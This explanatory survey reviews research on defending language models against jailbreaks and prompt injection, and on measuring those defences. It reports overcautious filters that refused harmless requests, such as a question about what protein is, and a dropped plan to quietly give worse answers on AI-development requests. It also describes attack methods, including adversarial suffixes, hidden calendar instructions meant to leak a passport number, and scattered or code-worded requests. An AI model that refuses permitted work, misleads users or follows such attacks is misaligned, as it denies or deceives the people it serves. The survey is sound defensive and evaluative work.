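Aligner, which rewrites the reply, was the worst option for Llama 3 and by far the slowest for both models. For a million requests, it would use about 2.3 billion extra tokens, compared with 87 million for the self-reminder. Xu and colleagues suspect that an inefficient implementation caused some of Aligner's delay. Their figures for the self-reminder are slightly uncertain, because 87 million tokens works out to 87 per request, but in their text they put it at fewer than 50.

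Hidden State Guard had the best average on both models but did poorly against some attacks. It reduced the success of ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over several turns, by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3. For an attack that translates requests into other languages, the reductions were 20% and 49%. Circuit breakers were weak against different attacks, including one on Llama 3 that hides the request in computer code. These differences support the researchers' suggestion to combine training with a filter, although they tested each defence only on its own.

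The utility tests for the defended Llama 3 consisted of problems in logic, arithmetic, probability, calculus and advanced mathematics, along with a question-answering test. Aligner lowered the scores because it sometimes rewrote correct answers. Circuit breakers lowered them slightly, and the other defences had little effect. But a filter is unlikely to mistake a calculus problem for an attack, and one that blocked every question about medicines could have scored just as well, so these tests are almost no use for measuring over-refusal.

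The two target models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The comparison also includes no method that rewrites the prompt, so it can't show whether training or paraphrasing is the better investment.

### Is a simple reminder enough?

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven freely available models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then tried four defences, including paraphrasing, on two of them. Another defence, a self-reminder, was an instruction to refuse harmful requests regardless of persona, encoding or hypothetical context. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for 20 prompts, half of them role play and half disguised with ciphers, unusual spelling or similar tricks.

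| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Blocking suspicious keywords | 35% | 25% |
| Self-reminder | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 5% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50% | 45% |

The self-reminder did best overall, and the researchers found no sign that it slowed the models down. Paraphrasing worked as well as the self-reminder on Llama 3.1 but not on Mistral, where it also increased the average time per prompt from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds. In the original paraphrasing experiment, some of the protection came from GPT-3.5 refusing to paraphrase harmful requests. Here each model paraphrased its own prompts, and Mistral may have provided less of this protection because it refuses less often than Llama. However, the rise from 50% to 60% amounts to only two prompts.

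Niloy and Rahaman call these results provisional. The reminder also had an advantage, because it named the kinds of disguise used in the test. Against Security Cube's wider range of attacks, a self-reminder was similarly effective on Llama 3 but much less effective on Mistral, where it reduced the success of persuasive prompts by only 1%. A reminder can only draw on the safety training a model already has, which would explain why it helps Llama more.

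Neither study measured how many harmless requests a model refuses after a reminder, which could be the reminder's main drawback. When Röttger and colleagues added a safety instruction to an early Mistral 7B, full refusals of safe questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%, and partial refusals from 0.8% to 9.2%. Cui and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe raised its refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts, but by about 55 points on hard harmless ones. The result was better for Mistral Large, whose refusal rate rose by about 20 points on the harmful prompts and 10 points on the hard harmless ones.

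The other three defences blocked none of the harmless prompts in Niloy and Rahaman's test, but the test had only ten. A defence that blocks one harmless prompt in ten on average would still block none of the ten about 35% of the time.

### How the judge changes the ranking

Niloy and Rahaman also ranked all seven models, testing each on 250 prompts that were either jailbreak prompts or plainly harmful requests. The ranking depended partly on which of two judges scored the replies. One was a fixed rule that counted a prompt as successful if the reply had at least 50 characters and no listed refusal phrase. The other was the model Phi-4, which classified replies as harmful, partly harmful, refused or confused.

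| Model | ASR, fixed rule | ASR, Phi-4, harmful or partly harmful | ASR, Phi-4, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 was the most vulnerable model according to the fixed rule and the least vulnerable when only fully harmful replies counted. Much of the difference arose because the rule matched "can't" with a straight apostrophe but not with a curly one, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks. Removing these would lower its attack success rate from 40.8% to about 21%, close to Phi-4's figure. The rule also counted as successes many long replies in which a model failed to decode the request.

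Phi-4's verdicts may also be wrong. It judged its own replies as well as the other models', was given only the first 500 characters of each, and labelled most of the harmful ones as only partly harmful. The researchers haven't yet validated its labels against human ones, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm.

The fixed rule's errors also matter for the defence results, because Niloy and Rahaman used the rule for all of them. Without a defence, it counted nine of Llama 3.1's 20 prompts as successful attacks. If it was wrong as often there as in the full test, about four of the nine were really refusals. The self-reminder and paraphrasing would then have reduced successful attacks from about five to at most one, rather than from nine to one.

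## What happens when attackers know about the defence?

Even a perfect judge can score only the attacks that researchers try. Most results so far come from static attacks, and a low ASR against these means only that old prompts no longer work. But attackers whose prompts fail will usually try something else, and they need only one prompt that works.

Attackers who know about a defence can adapt to it. If a filter flags gibberish, they can write fluent text. If the model has been trained to refuse certain wording, they can reword the request. They can also keep trying and use each reply to revise the next prompt.

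Repetition alone can make a big difference. Suppose a defence stops 95% of attempts, so its ASR is 5%. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 40 attempts works is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that detects the request behind one disguise may also detect it behind the next, which would lower this figure. Feedback from earlier attempts would help attackers and raise it.

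*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure called union coverage, the share of harmful requests that at least one version of an attack gets the model to answer. Suppose researchers try three versions on ten requests. One version succeeds on requests 1 to 3, another on requests 4 to 6, and the last only on request 7. The best version has an attack success rate of 30%, but an attacker who tries all three gets answers to 70% of the requests.

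Published defences have often done badly against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fixed disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, and that most successful jailbreaks came from attacks that adapted to the models' replies.

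### The Purple Problem

When a jailbreak succeeds, it can be hard to tell what went wrong. The developers' definition of harm may have wrongly left out the reply, or the defence may have failed to enforce a good definition.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, separated these possibilities by choosing an unambiguous rule. A reply is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise, so any failure must be a failure to enforce the rule.

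GPT-3.5 wrote 3,552 questions meant to elicit the forbidden word, such as what colour red and blue make. The researchers set aside 285 for testing and used the rest to develop defences for Vicuna, Llama 2 and a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, each with seven billion weights. The attacker had white-box access. The researchers reported defence success, the percentage of replies without the word, or 100% minus the ASR.

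They first fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimisation, using pairs of replies with and without "purple". The models then never said "purple" when answering ordinary questions, and their answers were still sensible. One model described the mixture of red and blue as a colour between the two. The researchers then searched for adversarial suffixes that would make the models use the word, and they succeeded on almost every prompt they attacked.

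Next came adversarial training. The researchers added one of ten suffixes to half of the training prompts and trained the models to avoid "purple" anyway. The models resisted ten new suffixes every time, but these came from a search against the earlier, fine-tuned models. When the researchers repeated the search against the adversarially trained models, the defence collapsed:

| Defence | Prompts | Defence success |
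|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary questions | 11–15% |
| Fine-tuning | Ordinary questions | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | Suffixes | At most 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | Ordinary questions | 99–100% |
| Adversarial training | Unseen suffixes found on the fine-tuned models | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Suffixes found on the adversarially trained models | 0–8.7% |

Without the final test, adversarial training would have looked like a complete success. Testing on unseen suffixes wasn't enough, because all of them exploited weaknesses in the model as it was before adversarial training.

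This was a weak form of adversarial training, though, because it used only ten suffixes, all prepared in advance. A method that keeps updating its suffixes during training, as R2D2 does, might have worked better.

The researchers also added three defences that work on the prompt to the fine-tuned models. The table shows defence success against ordinary suffixes, followed by success against the best adaptive attack:

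| Defence | LLaMA | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing by ChatGPT | 100% → 10.2% | 100% → 37.5% | 99.6% → 17.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.7% | 100% → 24.2% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 0% → 0% | 100% → 6.7% | 1.8% → 0% |

Paraphrasing seemed an almost perfect defence until Kim and colleagues wrote prompts whose suffixes would survive it. Jain and colleagues had already found that an attacker with the paraphraser's weights could get a suffix through unchanged. Kim and colleagues succeeded most of the time without the weights of their paraphraser, ChatGPT, so keeping the weights secret isn't enough protection.

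Researchers testing the perplexity filter made attacked prompts that had lower perplexity, on average, than real questions. They concluded that no perplexity threshold could separate the two. But they measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, and a filter that checks ten tokens at a time would probably have been harder to fool.

Kim and colleagues argue that if defences can't enforce such a simple rule, they are unlikely to enforce a complicated one. The worry is reasonable, but the test was easier for the attacker in some ways. Producing one forbidden word is much easier than producing pages of accurate, harmful instructions. ChatGPT also had no reason to refuse to paraphrase a question about colours, whereas it sometimes refuses to paraphrase a harmful request. The defenders had an advantage too, because they had perfectly labelled training data, which nobody has for real harm.

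### Why checking the output worked

A program can defend against the Purple Problem without fail by searching each finished reply for "purple" and blocking any reply that contains it. However the attacker changes the prompt, a successful attack has to produce the word, and the program will find it.

The other defences rely on indirect signs. A perplexity filter flags strange text, and a fine-tuned model has to generalise from its training questions. An attacker can look for a prompt that lacks those signs but still produces the forbidden output.

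Checking the output works perfectly here because the definition is perfect. Real harm has no perfect definition, so any filter, including a trained one, has to use an approximation, and attackers can look for harmful replies that the approximation misses.

Kim and colleagues used DecodingTrust, a set of tests that includes one for toxic language, to show how much the definition matters. The toxicity test scores replies with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. When the researchers used the same detector to block replies, GPT-4's toxicity fell from 41% to zero, and its score on a reading test didn't change. Any model would get a perfect toxicity score this way, even if the detector were often wrong, because the filter and the test would make the same mistakes.

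They then tried filtering answers with the classifier that HarmBench uses to judge attacks. It rejected 64.3% of Llama 2's answers on the reading test and cut the model's score from 51.7% to 16.8%. A definition of harm that seems adequate for scoring jailbreaks can therefore be far too broad for filtering answers to ordinary questions.

Kim and colleagues suggest combining output checks with training or prompt defences, so that fewer replies need to be blocked or regenerated and the checks cause less delay.

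### Gemini and hidden instructions

The Purple Problem used small models and an artificial rule. Google DeepMind tested some of the same defences on its commercial Gemini models, but against prompt injection instead of jailbreaks.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its developer's rules, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is usually the victim. An attacker hides instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. For example, a user might ask for a summary of her emails, and one of them might contain an instruction to send her passport number to a stranger. Ordinary refusal training may not help, because sending an email isn't harmful in itself. The model has to detect that the instruction didn't come from the user.

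Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each test, the model read a calendar entry containing hidden instructions to reveal a passport number from the conversation. Two of the three automated attacks, TAP and Actor-Critic, revise fluent text after each attempt, while the third, Beam Search, adds random tokens. The researchers developed the attacks on the undefended model for the static tests and on the model with the defence in place for the adaptive tests.

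Paraphrasing here meant rewording the calendar entry and leaving the user's request alone. The results were mixed:

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, paraphrasing, static | ASR, paraphrasing, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |

Adaptation made TAP more successful and the other two attacks less successful. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make the feedback too noisy for an automated search to follow, without removing the underlying weakness. A low ASR in an adaptive test can therefore mean that the attack adapted poorly. Across all eight defences, the adaptive version did at least as well as the static one in 16 of 24 comparisons. Since an attacker can use whichever version works better, researchers should report results for both.

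A classifier given only the user's request and Gemini's response did much better. It checked whether the model's action made sense given the request, and kept the ASR at or below 3% in the adaptive tests. Like backtranslation, it never reads the attacker's text directly. But it could miss an attack that resembles the user's own request, such as one that changes the forwarding address when the user asks to have her emails forwarded.

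Paraphrasing didn't reduce the quality of email summaries in an earlier test on Gemini 1.5 Flash. An automated judge scored 10,000 summaries of emails without hidden instructions, and the average was 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. Shi and colleagues consider this a minimal change. Earlier studies had found substantial losses from paraphrasing, but a summary leaves out most details anyway, and the user's own instructions stayed unchanged in this test. Shi and colleagues expect larger losses for complicated or detailed text.

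That earlier test also shows how quickly results can go out of date. Paraphrasing cut Actor-Critic's static ASR to 1% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 53% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack scenarios also differed, so the newer model may not explain the whole increase.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

Google DeepMind added prompt injections to the training data for Gemini 2.5. The researchers collected attacks that had worked and paired them with responses that ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked. They also used adversarial training with reinforcement learning.

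On 1,799 static attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the ASR fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 itself were much more successful:

| Where the instructions were | Attack | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar entry | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
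| Calendar entry | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar entry | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points on average, so the training probably helped even against adaptive attacks. It worked best against random tokens and worst against fluent text. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and TAP remained almost as effective as before on calendar entries.

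Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model than Gemini 2.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues think that its greater ability may have made it easier to attack with fluent text, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's.

They found no unacceptable loss of usefulness, and cite Gemini 2.5's strong position on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots. This is some evidence that developers can train a large model on attacks without ruining it, even though such training ruined some of the small ones. However, a leaderboard of general conversations might not show whether the model now ignores legitimate instructions in documents.

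Combining defences worked better. A warning not to reveal private information limited TAP's attack success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Without the warning, the rate on Gemini 2.5 was 94.6%, so most of the protection evidently came from the warning. The warning would also hinder users who want the model to share their details with someone they trust.

### Is there a proof that guardrails must fail?

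Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. By guardrails he means any rules, filters or training meant to keep a system within its developer's policy. Vassilev is a scientist at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

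The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent, finite set of mathematical rules will leave some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version of the theorem that concerns the length of computer programs:

1. Take all the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt.
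2. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker can verify a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then go through all prompts and proofs until it found that proof, and output x.
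4. This program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about log₂ n bits to store n. If the instructions take 1,000 bits and n is a million, the program has only about 1,020 bits. It outputs x but is much shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

So the checker cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many of them. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

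This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would produce it. A system that refuses every prompt also follows a finite rule, and no jailbreak can get past it. It would be useless, but it shows that any proof of this kind needs to take usefulness into account.

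Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle, but nobody has the resources to check every possible prompt.

His informal argument is more convincing. People can express the same harmful aim in endless ways, and many sentences have both innocent and harmful readings, so developers can't anticipate every prompt. The experiments with adaptive attacks support this view without relying on the theorem.

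Even if the proof were sound, it would give attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, as Vassilev points out. It also gives no estimate of how rare such prompts are, or whether the replies would be useful to a criminal. He argues that updating the guardrails still makes attacks harder, because prompts that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones.

### How much does an attack cost?

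In its June 2026 announcement of the proof, NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Vassilev says he aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

Jain and colleagues had made a similar case in 2023. They estimated that finding an adversarial suffix took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier, and argued that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. Their example was a method for cleaning images that no one had broken, apparently because an attack would take too much computation, although other researchers had found signs that it was insecure.

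The defences in the Purple Problem did make attacks take more work. Breaking the undefended LLaMA model took a 20-token suffix and 100 search steps. After fine-tuning, it took 100 tokens and 500 steps, and after adversarial training, 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. Adversarial training thus forced an attacker to run 23 times as many steps, and each step probably took more compute because the suffix was longer. But a university research group still had enough compute to run the attack.

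The Gemini results are less encouraging. An effective attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop. After adversarial fine-tuning, TAP needed 2,160 queries to reach its best attack success rate on calendar entries, down from 4,320. Training made the attack slightly less successful, but there is no sign that it made the attack more expensive.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's comparison of current models, makes cost the main measure. It estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend on average before finding a universal jailbreak, by testing candidates one at a time. In the simplest case,

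expected cost = cost of testing one candidate / share of candidates that work

If each test costs $2 and one candidate in 100 works, the attacker should expect to spend $200 for each successful jailbreak. Counting only the successes leaves out how many candidates were tested. Ten successes among 100 candidates suggest a much weaker defence than ten among 10,000.

When no candidate works, the researchers can estimate only a minimum cost. Suppose 300 randomly chosen candidates all fail. If 1% of such candidates worked, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the share that work is probably below 1%. The paper uses 95% confidence in a similar way to set its minimum of $14,200 for the most resistant systems. This figure applies to attackers who draw on the same kinds of candidates, and someone with a better idea might spend much less.

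The high cost of finding a jailbreak is also less reassuring if attackers can share what they find. One person may spend $14,200 on a universal jailbreak and publish it, and everyone else can then use it for almost nothing until the developer responds. Quick updates therefore matter as much as that initial cost. NIST also warns that a weakness in one company's system often turns up in another's.

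Nasr and colleagues argue for a higher standard, under which a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. This test is sensible for a system that guards information about dangerous weapons, since a government or a well-funded group could easily pay for a day of computing. For petty fraud, a cost of a few thousand dollars may make an attack pointless.

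## Which defences do deployed systems rely on?

Developers of the most capable models combine several defences because they expect attackers to get past some of them. Anthropic, for example, protects Claude Fable 5 with safety training, trained filters, after-the-fact monitoring for patterns of misuse, and access controls that limit who can use the model's riskiest abilities.

Anthropic controls access by offering the same model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access through verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. This presumably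 gave the company time to look for misuse.

OpenAI also uses trained filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject, such as biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the conversations that do. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can interrupt a reply or stop the model from using a tool. OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Google's adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 are forms of safety training.

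None of these accounts mentions paraphrasing chat prompts as a safeguard.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are language models trained to recognise harmful prompts and replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced them to stop universal jailbreaks. The researchers were most worried about people without scientific training who want to make a weapon. Such a person would need correct answers to many questions in a row and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

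The researchers built the filters in several steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and obtaining restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and replies on all these subjects. The rules supplied the labels, so people didn't have to label each example.
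3. Other programs translated and paraphrased the examples or added known jailbreaks. Another model invented new attacks.
4. The researchers trained one classifier on prompts and another on replies, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.

Paraphrasing therefore helps train the filter, even though nobody rewords the user's prompt. If a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new data.

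The output classifier has to judge a reply before it is complete, because users see the words as the model writes them. Its training minimises

L = λ × L_text + Σ CE(y, pₖ), summed over every token k in the reply

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₖ is the classifier's estimate of the probability of harm after k tokens. The cross-entropy, CE, grows as pₖ moves away from y. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which stabilises training, and λ sets its weight. The classifier learns to predict from an unfinished reply whether the complete reply will be harmful. If pₖ passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

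### What the attackers found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system worked, and most could revise a submission after learning which answers had passed. These conditions made the test much harder for the defence than the static attacks in most academic studies.

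The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged a reply.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would be unacceptable in a commercial chatbot.

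The most successful participants reworded questions to sound innocent, or asked for very long replies that were likely to contain some of the details the grader checked for. Sharma and colleagues think these participants mostly exploited the grading rather than defeating the filters. The filters and the grader both relied on approximate definitions of harm, unlike the output check in the Purple Problem.

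The researchers also used a random tenth of the participants' prompts to compare the defences:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

The filters stopped far more of these attacks than safety training did. Few attacks succeeded even without safety training, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that the answers were no longer very harmful.

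For the next version, the researchers used smaller classifiers, added more permitted subjects and adjusted the thresholds. They tested it on chemical weapons with automatically generated jailbreaks, including types missing from the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to below 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

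These figures are much more practical, but the human attackers spent their thousands of hours testing the prototype, not the system with the low refusal rate. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of subjects, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### A cheaper filter that reads both sides

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found two ways around the older design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so the input filter didn't detect it. An attacker could also make the model use innocent code names in its reply. The output filter didn't detect the harmful meaning because it checked the reply without the prompt.

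Such tricks can make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined scattering with disguised replies cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. But one attack lowered the score much less than the other, which suggests that attackers might find a disguise that does less damage.

The researchers therefore trained an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together. Backtranslation instead hides the prompt from its second model, so the attacker's words can't mislead that model. An exchange classifier is exposed to that risk because it may need the prompt to interpret the reply.

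This classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and later replaced that with a linear probe. The probe uses activations that the target model has already produced:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at one token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful, according to the probe. For a model with 27 billion weights, computing z takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

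A harmful reply often begins harmlessly, so training the probe to flag every token in it would cause false alarms. The researchers averaged z over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word wouldn't count for too much. They then gave each position t the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ/τ)

where zₜ is now the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3 would get weights of about 1%, 5% and 95%. The harmless opening therefore has little influence on the training.

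In the final system, the probe watches every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The decision then depends on both scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination works better than either part alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

People attacked each version with questions about the same kinds of weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

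| Version | Computing cost, older design = 100% | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new filters would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older ones still added about 24%.

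The improvement in safety is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could partly be luck. The questions and payments also changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody had found one for the version with two classifiers either, until experts outside the bounty programme found some with automated tools and considerable effort.

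Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But in their own comparison the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new system reduced refusals by about a third. The new system refused slightly more than the two intermediate versions. They measured its rate on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the filter running in the background.

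### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its replies. When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

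Fable's filters were very cautious. One journalist triggered them just by asking what protein is, as he recounts in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and these filters covered more subjects.

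Thezvi defends this caution, arguing that Anthropic would never have released the model without strict filters. If it had not been released, users who now get Opus for 5% of their requests would have had Opus for all of them.

Anthropic had also planned to give worse answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Critics objected to the secrecy, much as they had objected to DALL·E 3's hidden rewriting. Within about a day, Anthropic agreed to openly send these requests to Opus 4.8.

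On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that the researchers had presented a security test as an ordinary request to repair code.

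Paraphrasing would probably not have stopped this, because an honest programmer might make the same request in the same words. A filter can check what the model finds in the code, but knowing about a vulnerability helps both programmers who want to fix it and attackers who want to exploit it.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

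Anthropic explains these false alarms by what it calls a safety margin. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as developing exploits
- lower-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find
- harmless work, such as debugging

Fable 5's filters are designed to block everything in the top two groups. They also block much of the lower-risk work, and sometimes harmless work, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters is unlikely to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique reached only this lower-risk or harmless work.

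### Was the suspension out of proportion?

Techzine called the jailbreak trivial and the government's response outsized, though it admitted knowing little about the details. Anthropic's tests support this view. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. According to ypyl's summary *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the company had called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

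*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable, and that the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that the jailbreak was minor. It also says it reviewed the evidence over the two weeks after the order, so officials may not have known on 12 June how little the technique added.

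Still, Anthropic's later decisions make the suspension look excessive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, says that all users may search source code for vulnerabilities. This was the main activity in Amazon's report, and Anthropic was allowing it less than three months after the suspension. Fable 5.1 also had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, though more than Claude Opus 5.

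Anthropic also relaxed the biology filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they blocked about 85% less after a change in August, but still stopped work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could help someone make a weapon.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no common way to decide. Anthropic published a draft scale in July. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar one, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each:

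| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to having the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

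Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the other two factors measure likelihood. All four are combined into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new hardly increases the danger, however easy it is to use.

The same jailbreak can therefore get different scores at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before then would have been dangerous. Today the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

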